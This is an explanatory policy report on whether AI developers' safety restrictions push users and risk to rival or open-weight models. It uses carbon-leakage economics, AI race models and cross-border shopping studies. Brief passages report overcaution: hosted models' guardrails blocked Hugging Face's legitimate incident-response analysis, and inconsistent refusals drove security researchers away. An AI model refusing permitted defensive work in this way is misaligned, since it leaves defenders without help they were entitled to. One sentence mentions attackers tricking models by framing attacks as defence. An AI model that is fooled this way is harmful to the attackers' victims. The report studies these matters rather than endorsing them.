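# Do one AI developer's safety rules push risk to its rivals? What cross-border spillovers can and cannot tell us

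## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable current AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known examples. Each refuses some uses of its models for safety reasons, but none controls the whole market, so a person turned away by one company can try another. People who work on AI policy disagree about what follows from that.

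Some hold that a developer who refuses a dangerous use only sends the user to a less careful rival. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's published plan for managing catastrophic risks. It writes that if one developer paused to build safety measures while others continued without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (2026), Hall quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who argues that once anyone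 can download a capable model, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious people elsewhere.

Their opponents reply that this excuse would justify almost any conduct, and that hardly anyone who offers it has measured anything. *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, a short essay from Butterflies and Wheels, starts from Tony Blair's remark in 2002 that if Britain closed its arms industry, someone else would supply the arms. It applies the same reasoning to a mugger whose companion would have robbed the same old man anyway. *marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, gives the example of a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that its conduct is not made acceptable by a second laboratory that is just as careless.

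Both replies are about blame, while the claim they answer is mostly about effects. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, ordinarily compare an act with what would have happened otherwise, so it matters a great deal to them whether someone else would certainly have done the same. The Butterflies and Wheels essay tries to connect blame and effects by claiming, too quickly, that even for a consequentialist an act with bad results is wrong whatever others would have done. Courts do not always make the comparison that consequentialists do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No mine could have changed the outcome through its own precautions alone, but in some jurisdictions a court would still hold all five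 liable.

The complaint about measurement is harder to dismiss, and it has a precedent in a dispute over coal. The US Bureau of Land Management approved four coal leases in Wyoming, reasoning that refusing them would not lower national emissions because other producers would replace whatever coal it withheld. In 2017 an appeals court found the agency's studies arbitrary for leaving out data relevant to the choice, according to the summary in Justia's *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The judges also called the assumption of "perfect substitution" irrational in itself and contrary to basic supply and demand, though they let the leases stand, as E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal* recounts. Coal is a poor model for software in many ways, but "the user will just go elsewhere" also assumes perfect substitution. Anthropic concedes that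 the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

### What developers restrict, and where users can go instead

A safety restriction is any limit a developer puts on its own model for the sake of safety. The most familiar kind is refusal, where developers train a model to decline certain requests. Developers also run classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic lists such classifiers among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for trusted users. A restriction can also be softer, as when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 handed cybersecurity questions to an older model in July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

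Usage rules are the terms a customer accepts, and a developer enforces them by watching for violations and closing accounts. Vetted access loosens the limits for people who have shown who they are and what they do. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program both offer it to security professionals. A developer can also delay a model, never release it, or release it to very few people. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave only hand-picked users access to Mythos, which it presented as a highly sensitive model for cybersecurity. Limits imposed by a government are not the developer's choice, even if the user notices no difference. For example, Anthropic did not choose the export restrictions that the United States put on Mythos and Fable in June 2026.

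Most of these restrictions work because the model runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can see each request and refuse it. Rival hosted services work the same way, so a user who switches to one faces different rules, which may or may not be laxer. By contrast, anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model), run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Such models are popular. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight in August 2026. That ranking measures the volume of text processed on one marketplace and doesn't show why customers chose those models.

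Users can also turn to specialised apps, such as companion chatbots and image generators, whose makers add their own rules to whichever model they run. Foreign providers can fall into any of these categories, because they are distinguished by the government they answer to. GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu AI, is both foreign and open-weight, and it appears in nearly every account of users leaving American models.

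How much a user gives up by leaving a developer depends partly on the harness, the software that sits between the user and the model and determines what the model does. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, Schneier argues that smaller and cheaper open models with a sophisticated harness can equal frontier ones. If he is right, comparing models without their harnesses overstates what the user gives up.

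### Measuring what moves

Suppose a chain of shops stops selling large fireworks while roadside stalls go on selling them.

*Displacement* is use that moves to another supplier because of a restriction and would not otherwise have moved there, as when a customer who would have bought rockets at the chain buys them at a stall. The second condition is the difficult one to establish. Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, says inconsistent refusals push serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM. If his account is accurate, that is displacement. Paolo Stagno of the firm CrowdFense also prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities, but he wants to keep sensitive flaws from leaking into the cloud, a reason that would apply even if hosted models never refused anything. Begeek reports both men's views in one article about researchers whom restrictions drive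 away, and a simple count of researchers using open-weight models would not distinguish between them either.

The *leakage rate* is the share of use lost by the restricted supplier that moves to unrestricted ones. If the chain sells a hundred fewer rockets and the stalls sell forty more as a result, the leakage rate is 40%, and total use falls by sixty rockets. The idea comes from climate policy. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the rise in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the fall inside them.

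A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so climate economists only need to know how much of the emissions moves elsewhere. A use of AI may be more dangerous at one supplier than at another, so this report also uses the *harm ratio*, which is the expected harm per use at the rival divided by the expected harm per use at the restricted supplier. If stall rockets injure three buyers in ten thousand and the chain's rockets injured one, the harm ratio is 3. With 40% of the chain's buyers switching to the stalls, the chain's decision adds an average of 1.2 injuries for each one it prevents, which slightly raises the total.

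An average of this kind can hide who is displaced, and restrictions displace harmless users too. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suffered a break-in and tried to use hosted frontier models to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 recorded events. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which were full of real attack code. The company, a defender in this case, then did the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face did not take this as an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But the leakage rate could be the same for a restriction that displaces only defenders as for one that displaces only attackers, even though their effects are very different.

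*Circumvention* is getting round a restriction to keep using the restricted supplier instead of moving to a rival, for example by hiding one's location. At the chain, a customer could do this by borrowing a professional's licence to buy the rockets. AsiaOne mentions attackers who tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence. Those attackers do not appear in rivals' figures, so anyone who looked only at those figures might conclude that the restriction had stopped them.

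In competition law, the *diversion ratio* is the share of customers leaving one product who go to a particular other product. If 15 of every 100 customers who leave the chain go to the stall on Mill Road, the diversion ratio from the chain to that stall is 15%. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluating competition* uses the measure to judge mergers, counting the unit sales a product loses when its terms change, such as when its price rises. A refusal is also a change of terms, but customers who leave over price may not resemble customers who leave because a model would not help them write malware, so a diversion ratio from ordinary market data may not predict well where the second group goes.

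*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds over a stated baseline. For example, a sixth stall on a street that has five adds fewer injuries than the first stall in a town with none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses marginal risk as one criterion for identifying the dangers that most deserve a developer's attention, which are those where a new model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several, including human performance, the models of 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI with one that already contains the most dangerous models available, and warns that each new model can look safe against the second baseline while the total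 risk rises.

A reader of *marginal risk is bs* worked through an extreme case. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then, and the outcome depends entirely on whoever builds it first. The chance of catastrophe is about 89% with all three developers and about 86% with only two. The third developer's marginal risk is therefore under three percentage points, even though no one would call the total risk acceptable.

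### Three ways for risk to move

The claim that a restriction moves risk to rivals most plainly means that users switch to them. Direct evidence on whether they do comes from counts of use before and after a restriction, and from records of particular refusals and what the refused users did next. Studies of shoppers at state borders provide indirect evidence, by analogy. The best use a border-discontinuity design, which compares places just on either side of a legal border, where little but the law differs.

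A different claim is that rivals lower their own safeguards. This can happen without any user switching developers, so usage data cannot detect it. The relevant evidence is how companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on which capabilities call for which safeguards, change between versions, and the order of events when one company changes course. Williams and colleagues worry that one company's defection from safety norms could start a race to the bottom. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in early 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. In both accounts, laxity at one company spreads to others, which is a reason for a developer to keep its restrictions. The evidence would count against restrictions only if it showed a rival loosening its rules to win customers that another developer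 had refused.

The claim may instead be that rivals gain money and influence. Anthropic's fear of losing its ability to do safety research falls under this version. The relevant figures are revenue, investment and market share, and it is easy to infer too much from them. AsiaOne links American guardrails to a boost for Chinese open models and notes that Zhipu AI raised about $4 billion in a share sale in July 2026, with its stock up nearly ninefold since January. But Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came out only in June, and AsiaOne also reports that it nearly matches the American models at lower cost. That would attract customers even if no one had refused them anything.

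Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A handful of attackers could switch supplier and cause nearly all the harm without noticeably changing any developer's revenue. A developer could also lose a large and profitable group of security professionals who pose no danger.

### The border comparison, term by term

The analogy with cross-border shopping pairs off as follows.

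| Cross-border shopping | AI |
|---|---|
| State that restricts a product | Developer that restricts its own model |
| Neighbouring state with a laxer law | Rival hosted service, open-weight model, specialised app or foreign provider |
| The border | The difference in rules between suppliers |
| Travel cost | Switching cost: finding an alternative, paying for it, setting it up, accepting any loss of capability |
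| Resident who buys across the border | User who switches (displacement) |
| Resident who buys illegally at home | User who gets round the restriction (circumvention) |
| Sales and tax revenue lost to the neighbour | Revenue and influence lost to rivals |

Travel cost is the main factor in the shopping studies, and economists can measure it in miles, but switching cost has no such unit. Williams and colleagues think it is probably low in most cases, though higher for someone moving from a hosted model to an open-weight one, which the user may have to run on their own hardware. They add that a malicious user has to know which model will help, and may otherwise stay with a famous but less capable one.

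The comparison is inexact in other ways. A state's law binds every seller in the state, but a developer's rules bind only that developer, so a user can avoid them by opening a rival's model in another browser tab. A border also puts different people under different rules, which gives economists a comparison group. Most people with an internet connection can choose from much the same AI suppliers, so there is seldom a similar group with different access to compare them with. Users can also combine models on a single task. Williams and colleagues think two unguarded models together would probably offer a malicious user more than one would. If so, a restriction at one developer still withholds something from a user who has already found a rival.

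AI developers can reproduce each other's capabilities after a *copying lag*, the time between one developer reaching a capability and others offering a comparable one. The table has no row for this because nothing in cross-border shopping corresponds to it.

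## Models of leakage and the arithmetic of net harm

A restriction can send some users to a more dangerous supplier and still reduce total harm, because other users give up. Whether it does depends on how many users switch, how many give up and how much more dangerous the rival is.

### The break-even condition

Suppose users make Q requests of some kind each month and the developer stops serving them. A share *s* of the requests goes to rivals, a share *c* continues at the same developer because users get around the restriction, and a share *x* stops. The shares add up to one. The expected harm per use is h₀ at the restricted developer and h₁ at the rival.

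Before the restriction, expected harm is Q·h₀. Afterwards the requests that moved cause Q·s·h₁. The circumventing requests cause Q·c·h₀, if they are as harmful as they were before, and the requests that stopped cause nothing. Subtract the old total from the new one, replace 1 − c with s + x, and the result is

change in harm = Q[s·h₁ − (s + x)·h₀].

The restricted developer has lost s + x and rivals have gained s, so the leakage rate L is s/(s + x). Dividing the bracket by (s + x)·h₀ turns it into L·(h₁/h₀) − 1. Harm therefore falls only if

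h₁/h₀ < 1/L.

The left side is the harm ratio. At a leakage rate of 25%, the restriction does net harm only if the rival is more than four times as dangerous per use. At 80%, a rival that is 1.25 times as dangerous is enough to cancel the benefit.

In an invented example, a developer receives 10,000 requests a month, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a harmful incident. After the restriction, 3,000 requests go to a rival, 2,000 continue by circumventing it and 5,000 stop. The leakage rate is 3,000 out of the 8,000 requests the developer no longer receives, or 37.5%, so the break-even harm ratio is about 2.7. The table gives expected monthly incidents for one rival below that ratio and one above it.

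| Requests that | Before | After, harm ratio 2 | After, harm ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| move to the rival | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| continue by circumvention | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| stop | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **14** |

If nobody stops, the leakage rate is 100% and the break-even harm ratio is 1. Total harm then stays the same if the rival is as safe as the restricted developer, and the developer only loses customers. If some users stop and the rest move to an equally safe rival, the restriction reduces harm. So someone who calls a restriction pointless has to believe that leakage is nearly full, and someone who calls it harmful also has to believe that the rival is more dangerous.

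Circumvention does not appear in the break-even condition and affects only the size of the change in harm. If nine in ten users get round the restriction, the good or harm it does is a tenth of what it would be if nobody did. This assumes that requests that get round the restriction are as harmful as they were before. If getting round it makes them *k* times as harmful, perhaps because the developer can no longer tell who is asking, total harm changes by a further Q·c·(k − 1)·h₀.

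A more serious weakness is that h₀ is an average. Suppose the 5,000 requests that stopped in the example came from curious people who would never have hurt anyone, and the requests that moved had been causing eight of the ten incidents. The leakage rate is still 37.5%, but a rival only 1.25 times as dangerous raises the total number of incidents from ten to twelve, even though half of the use has stopped. Weighting each request by its expected harm corrects the error and gives a leakage rate of 100%, because none of the harmful requests stopped. People with a serious purpose, good or bad, will probably look harder for an alternative than people who are idly trying something out. If so, a leakage rate that counts uses will be too low for this calculation. The formula also leaves out the good that refused requests would have done.

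### What climate economists have simulated

Economists have worked on this problem for decades in climate policy, where some countries charge for carbon emissions and others do not. Most recent work concerns emissions trading systems, in which a government limits total emissions and issues permits that companies buy and sell.

The leakage ratio in this literature already includes the harm ratio. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) measures leakage in tonnes of carbon, so each tonne of steel counts for more if its production moves to a dirtier furnace abroad. For production that moves, the ratio equals L multiplied by h₁/h₀, and a value above 100% means the policy has raised total emissions. That can happen even if much of the production stays at home or ends altogether.

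*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) sorts the causes of leakage into several channels. Governments worry most about competitiveness. A carbon price raises the cost of making cement or steel at home, so foreign producers without that cost take market share, and over time companies build their next plants abroad. Leakage also occurs through fuel prices. When the participating countries burn less coal and oil, world prices fall and people elsewhere burn more, even if no factory moves and no customer changes supplier. A study by Kuik and Gerlagh, summarised by the IPCC, found that this fuel-price effect was the main source of leakage from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that bound only industrialised countries. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl) shows that the two channels reinforce each other.

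Users who switch AI developers correspond to the loss of market share. The fuel-price channel has a weaker counterpart in computing capacity. A developer that serves fewer requests may leave more chips for others to rent, but safety refusals probably reduce use too little to affect the rental price. Chen and colleagues also describe a technology channel that works in the opposite direction, in which companies under a carbon price develop cleaner methods and companies elsewhere adopt them. A developer that publishes a cheap way to screen dangerous requests could help its rivals in the same way.

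Most estimates of leakage come from computable general equilibrium models, which simulate how prices and production adjust across a whole economy. Branger and Quirion gathered 310 estimates from 25 studies published between 2004 and 2012. Without border measures, the estimates typically lay between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14% and a maximum of 41%. Chen and colleagues, who also reviewed 25 simulation studies, report a much wider range, from −8% to 90%, and a mean of 27%. The results differ partly because their sample includes more models of single sectors, such as electricity, in which estimated leakage tends to be higher.

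Leakage depends heavily on the size of the participating group in both reviews. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, covering another ten percentage points of world emissions lowers the leakage rate by nearly five points. They cite one simulation in which leakage through the competitiveness channel drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort. An AI developer acting alone is a small group by this standard, unless no other developer has the capability in question.

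*Climate change policy, market structure, and carbon leakage* (Babiker, 2005) reports the best-known leakage rate above 100%. In one version of its model, leakage reached 130%, so climate policy in the industrialised countries raised global emissions. The IPCC traces the high figures to three assumptions: production gets cheaper per unit as it grows, a few large companies respond to one another strategically, and buyers treat a product as identical whichever country it comes from. Under other assumptions, the same study gave 25%. The IPCC also lists reasons to doubt the high figures. Tradable energy-intensive industries account for only 15–20% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions, governments tend to exempt companies that threaten to leave, and transport costs, product variety and incomplete information all favour local producers.

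Babiker's assumptions may fit AI better than they fit steel. Only a few companies train frontier models, which are very expensive to train but cheap to serve to one more user. For many tasks, users will accept any of several models. AI also has practically none of the transport costs that protect local cement works. But even complete relocation does not push carbon leakage above 100% unless the foreign plants are dirtier. The equivalent for AI is a rival whose safeguards are worse for the particular use in question, and a model of market structure cannot show whether they are.

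Leakage can also be negative, meaning that regulation lowers emissions outside the regulated area as well as inside it. *Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) shows this in a model with two sectors, one of which faces a higher carbon tax. The model assumes that the two sectors' products are imperfect substitutes for consumers, and that firms can cut carbon by using more of a clean input, such as capital, which is fixed in total supply but can move between sectors. The tax makes one product more expensive, so consumers buy more of the other, which raises emissions in the untaxed sector. But the taxed firms also draw capital away from the untaxed sector to cut their carbon, which shrinks that sector.

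The net effect on the untaxed sector's emissions is proportional to σ_U − σ_Y, where σ_U measures how readily consumers switch products and σ_Y measures how readily taxed firms replace carbon with capital. Leakage is negative when firms replace carbon more readily than consumers switch products. In a numerical example with a 10% rise in the tax and fairly inflexible consumers, the untaxed sector's emissions rise by about 1% if taxed firms cannot replace carbon at all and fall by about 4% if they can replace it easily.

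AI developers also compete for scarce researchers and chips. A developer that shifted a large share of both into safety work might conceivably slow its rivals by bidding those inputs away from them. But an ordinary refusal uses so little of either that the effect would be negligible. AI users also probably switch providers more readily than electricity customers do, which makes positive leakage more likely.

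### What happened under emissions trading

Researchers who studied emissions trading after the fact have found less leakage than the simulations predicted, at least in trade. Chen and colleagues pooled 13 estimates from three studies and could not distinguish the effect on international trade from zero. They also found no clear effect on transfers of emissions within companies, although some regulated firms in China's regional pilot schemes shifted emissions to unregulated sister firms. There was stronger evidence of leakage in two other areas.

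One is electricity. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative requires power plants in several northeastern US states to hold permits, while plants in neighbouring states need none. The pooled estimates suggest that coal-fired generation outside the regulated area rose slightly. The estimated increase in other generation, mostly gas, is much larger but very uncertain. Gas plants emit less carbon than coal plants, so some of the power that moved across the boundary came with lower emissions than before, and its harm ratio was below 1. In simulations of California's carbon market, where electricity also crosses state lines, leakage was 42% to 45%.

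The other is investment. Companies under emissions trading put more of their new investment into places without it. In China's pilot schemes, they began doing so within about three years, at an average carbon price of only about $5 a tonne. Chen and colleagues found no simple relation between the price and the amount of leakage.

One reason simulations and observations differ is that they measure different quantities. A simulation adds up leakage through every channel in the world economy, whereas a study of past data usually follows one channel, such as cement imports or the location of subsidiaries, and misses fuel burned on another continent because oil became cheaper. A study can therefore find no effect on trade even when total leakage is substantial.

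The policies also differed from the ones in the models. In the early years of the European system, governments gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, and many companies could pass their remaining costs on to customers. For many of them, energy was a small part of total cost. Recessions and swings in demand also changed trade more than the carbon price did, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. Simulations can hold such events constant, but their results depend heavily on assumptions about how easily buyers switch between countries. Many also do not allow capital to move, so they leave out the investment leakage that later studies observed.

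A low leakage rate after an AI restriction would need the same scrutiny. If a developer exempts vetted professionals, it keeps many of the users most likely to leave, much as free permits kept steelmakers in Europe. A low rate would then be little evidence about a restriction without exemptions. Electricity looks most like AI among the industries in this literature, because the product is nearly interchangeable, connections to other suppliers already exist, and buyers seldom care which plant supplies them. Simulations and later estimates also agree best for electricity, and both point to leakage.

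### Border carbon adjustment

The standard remedy is border carbon adjustment. A government charges importers for the carbon emitted abroad in making their goods, so that those goods carry roughly the same carbon cost as domestic ones. Some versions also refund domestic companies the carbon cost of the goods they export. In the formula, the charge reduces *s* by making the alternative more expensive.

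In the simulations that Branger and Quirion reviewed, the mean leakage ratio was 6% with border adjustment and 14% without it. After allowing for differences between the studies, they estimate that border adjustment lowers the ratio by about six percentage points. Covering all sectors instead of only heavy industry lowers it by a further eleven points or so, and refunds to exporters lower it by about four. Chen and colleagues find a reduction of nearly eight points from border adjustment in their sample. Neither reduction eliminates leakage, because a charge on imported steel does not stop leakage through fuel prices.

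The European Union is phasing in its version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, between 2026 and 2034 as it withdraws free permits from the industries covered (Frontier Economics, 2026). Montrone, Wehrl and Scholz (2026) point out that the mechanism evens out carbon costs on imports but not exports, so European companies may still lose customers in countries with weaker climate policies. Border adjustment also shifts part of the cost of climate policy onto countries outside the group, and legal scholars dispute whether world trade rules permit it.

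An AI developer has no equivalent power, because it cannot put a charge on the use of someone else's model. A government could come closer by applying one set of safety requirements to every hosted model sold in its territory, foreign or domestic, though it would have no point of sale at which to check an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. The carbon simulations also show that leakage falls as more of the market joins. That lesson applies more easily to AI, because developers can act on it without a border measure if enough of them adopt the same restriction.

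### When rivals choose their own safety level

The formula so far treats h₁, the rival's harm per use, as fixed. But a rival may respond to another developer's restriction by changing its own safeguards, which affects its existing users as well as new ones. If the rival already handles M requests of the relevant kind, a change from h₁ to h₁′ adds M·(h₁′ − h₁) to the total, and h₁′ replaces h₁ in the formula.

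This term can easily be the largest. In the earlier example with a harm ratio of 2, the restriction lowered expected incidents from 10 to 8. Suppose the rival was already serving 20,000 similar requests and loosens its safeguards so that each request becomes 10% more harmful. Its existing users then cause 4 more incidents and the displaced users add 0.6, which turns a fall of 2 into a rise of 2.6. If the rival tightened its safeguards by 10% instead, the benefit would more than triple. Researchers use strategic models to try to predict whether rivals will loosen or tighten their safeguards.

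*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing to another. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

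When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At any higher level, the second team would rather cut its own precautions and win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

Suppose the leader commits to full safety whatever the others do. A single rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to slightly over 20%. The leader loses the race, but the outcome is much safer because the rival no longer needs to hurry. But if there is a third team 0.05 behind the second, those two race each other, the second chooses a safety level of 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises to 95%. In this model, a leader's restraint can be very good or very bad, depending on how closely matched the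 followers are.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude more broadly that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill, and that better information about the other teams can too. These results depend on two assumptions, that precautions slow a team down and that finishing first is worth far more than finishing second. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the model applies to any technology with those two features. Delaying or withholding an AI model fits these assumptions fairly well, but refusing to help users write malware does not, since it hardly slows the developer's research.

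*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize without guaranteeing it, while a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. In the main scenario, three competing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises their joint payoff stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the labs race at the assumed speed.

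If only one of Gan's labs adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow down part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. If the lab slows only a little, though, its rivals may speed up instead. Their odds of winning improve when it slows, so each has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious, but an extra month's lead also improves each rival's odds by more than before. Rivals slow down if the prize is large enough compared with what a lab keeps even when it loses. With three labs, the prize has to be more than three times as large, and in Gan's main scenario it is exactly three times as large. Whether a rival slows down or speeds up in response to a small act of restraint therefore depends on a ratio that nobody has measured.

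Labs in Gan's model also offset safety measures that everyone adopts. When every lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, the labs raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to about 54%.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gets a different result from a model in which two firms adjust their speed continuously and can stop altogether. Both firms pause without any government telling them to if their capabilities are equal and only slightly above the safe level, but both race if their capabilities are further above it. The firms can respond to each other's position at every moment, whereas in the two previous models each firm picks one level and keeps to it. Restraint by one company is more likely to spread if rivals can see it and react before they commit themselves.

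*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) has two players, a company that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. They are not competitors, and they share the revenue. The model maker invests in performance and safety first, and the specialist can then add more of each. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company. Customers pay more for safer products, so both companies invest in some safety even without a rule.

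In the simplest numerical case, the product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation, and each company contributes half. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The model maker can now spend nothing on safety, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.4 alone to sell anything. The model maker's revenue falls slightly, but it saves its whole safety budget, so its profit rises. The specialist does the minimum, and the product's safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind lowers safety whenever costs rise with the square of investment and both companies would have invested in safety and performance anyway. In their analysis, a rule for the model maker alone never lowers safety, and well-chosen rules for both companies can raise safety and leave both better off.

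The result depends on the model maker moving first. It knows what the law will force the specialist to do and leaves the safety work to it. Two rivals selling separate products have no shared level of safety that one can leave the other to supply, so the theoretical model is poor evidence that one developer's restrictions make its competitors more careless. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that it does not measure the effect of any existing law. It is more relevant to the specialised apps that run on a developer's model, where the developer's restriction on its own model resembles a minimum standard for the model maker, the case that does not backfire. But in the theoretical model the specialist can only add safety, whereas anyone who adapts an open-weight model can remove safeguards.

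*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also studies a provider and the companies that build on its model, and finds that competition among those companies generally leads to more spending on safety. The companies bear costs when something goes wrong, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the provider invests in safety so it can charge them more. In the race models, competition has the opposite effect because safety work slows a developer down and no customer pays for it. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot has good reason to pay for a model that does not embarrass it. But the victims of a cyberattack are usually not customers of the company that supplied the attacker's AI, so their losses do not affect what anyone will pay for the model.

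## What studies at state borders measure

None of these models can provide a leakage rate, so economists have to measure it by counting what people buy on each side of a border where the rules differ. They have done this at city, state and national borders for soft drinks, cigarettes, cannabis and guns.

### Comparing neighbours

A city that taxes soft drinks differs from one that doesn't in income, weather and habits, among other things, so we can learn little about the tax's effect by comparing their sales. A border-discontinuity design reduces this problem by comparing places a few miles apart on either side of a border, where residents have the same weather, see the same television advertisements and shop at the same chains. If sales on the two sides rose and fell together for years and then diverged when a law took effect on one side, the law is the most likely cause.

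Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. The researcher takes the change in sales on the side of the border with the new law and subtracts the change on the other side over the same period. This removes permanent differences between the two places, along with anything that affects both equally, such as a hot summer.

The stores just across the border make the best comparison, but they are also where displaced buyers go. Suppose a law cuts sales at home by 40 units, and 25 of those reappear across the border. Subtracting the change across the border from the change at home gives a fall of 65, but sales at home fell by only 40, and total sales by 15. The comparison counts each displaced purchase twice, once as a sale lost at home and again as growth that home would have had without the law.

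Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks is an example of how large this error can get. The tax began on 1 January 2017 at 1.5 cents an ounce and raised shelf prices by about a third. *The Impact of Soda Taxes* (Seiler, Tuchman and Yao, 2020) found that the average city store had been selling about 122,000 ounces of taxed drinks a week and lost about 56,000 of them, or 46%. The average store outside the city but within two miles of its limits gained almost 64,000. A researcher who used those nearby stores as the comparison group would estimate that the tax cut sales in the city by 120,000 ounces per store, or 98%. If the gains outside the city are counted as displaced purchases, the true net fall was 22%.

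One way to avoid this problem is to choose a comparison group further away. Seiler and colleagues compared Philadelphia only with stores more than six miles outside it, and estimated the change at nearer stores separately. They then checked the six-mile cutoff by looking for gains at stores six to ten miles out, and found none. Roberto and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Beverage Tax on Sugar-Sweetened and Artificially Sweetened Beverages*, used Baltimore as the comparison. Hardly anyone in Philadelphia would go to Baltimore to buy soft drinks, but Baltimore is less similar to Philadelphia than neighbouring areas are, because it has its own local events and shoppers.

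The other way out is to stop treating the displaced buyers as a nuisance and study the shops that receive them.

### Cannabis in Washington and Oregon

Shops in Washington State began selling recreational cannabis in July 2014. Shops in neighboring Oregon could not until 1 October 2015. For those fifteen months, Oregonians had to leave the state to buy from a legal recreational shop, which for people in Portland was a short drive across the Columbia River. Hansen, Miller and Weber (2017), in *Federalism, Partial Prohibition, and Cross-Border Sales*, reasoned that if Oregonians accounted for part of the sales at Washington shops near the river, those shops' sales should drop once Oregonians could buy at home.

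Washington requires its shops to report every sale, so the economists had the weight, price and product type for each transaction in the state. They added up weekly sales for four regions: the counties along Oregon, those along Idaho, those along Canada, and the interior. For the Oregon border, they fitted one straight line to about eight weeks of sales before 1 October and another to about eight weeks after, then measured the jump between the lines at that date. A statewide rule change in the same week could also have caused a jump, so they subtracted the jump in the interior. This subtraction is why they call the method differences-in-discontinuities. They used the Idaho and Canadian borders as a check, since Oregon's opening should have made little difference there, and the weight sold in both regions barely moved.

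Along the Oregon border, the weight of cannabis sold fell by 36% and the number of sales by 28%. An early version of the study had put the drop at 41% in three days, according to the University of Oregon's *Oregon's legalization quickly cut Washington border pot sales*. The later version also gives 41% if it leaves out the first week, when some buyers had yet to change their habits. (Both figures are a little high. Hansen and colleagues read a fall of 0.36 in the natural logarithm of sales as 36%, but the exact conversion is about 30%.)

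The drop was concentrated in large purchases. Sales of more than six grams fell by 58%, while the smallest sales hardly changed, which suggests that Oregonians had been stocking up on cannabis to take home. Shops near the river lost the most sales, and those more than 20 miles from a crossing lost almost none.

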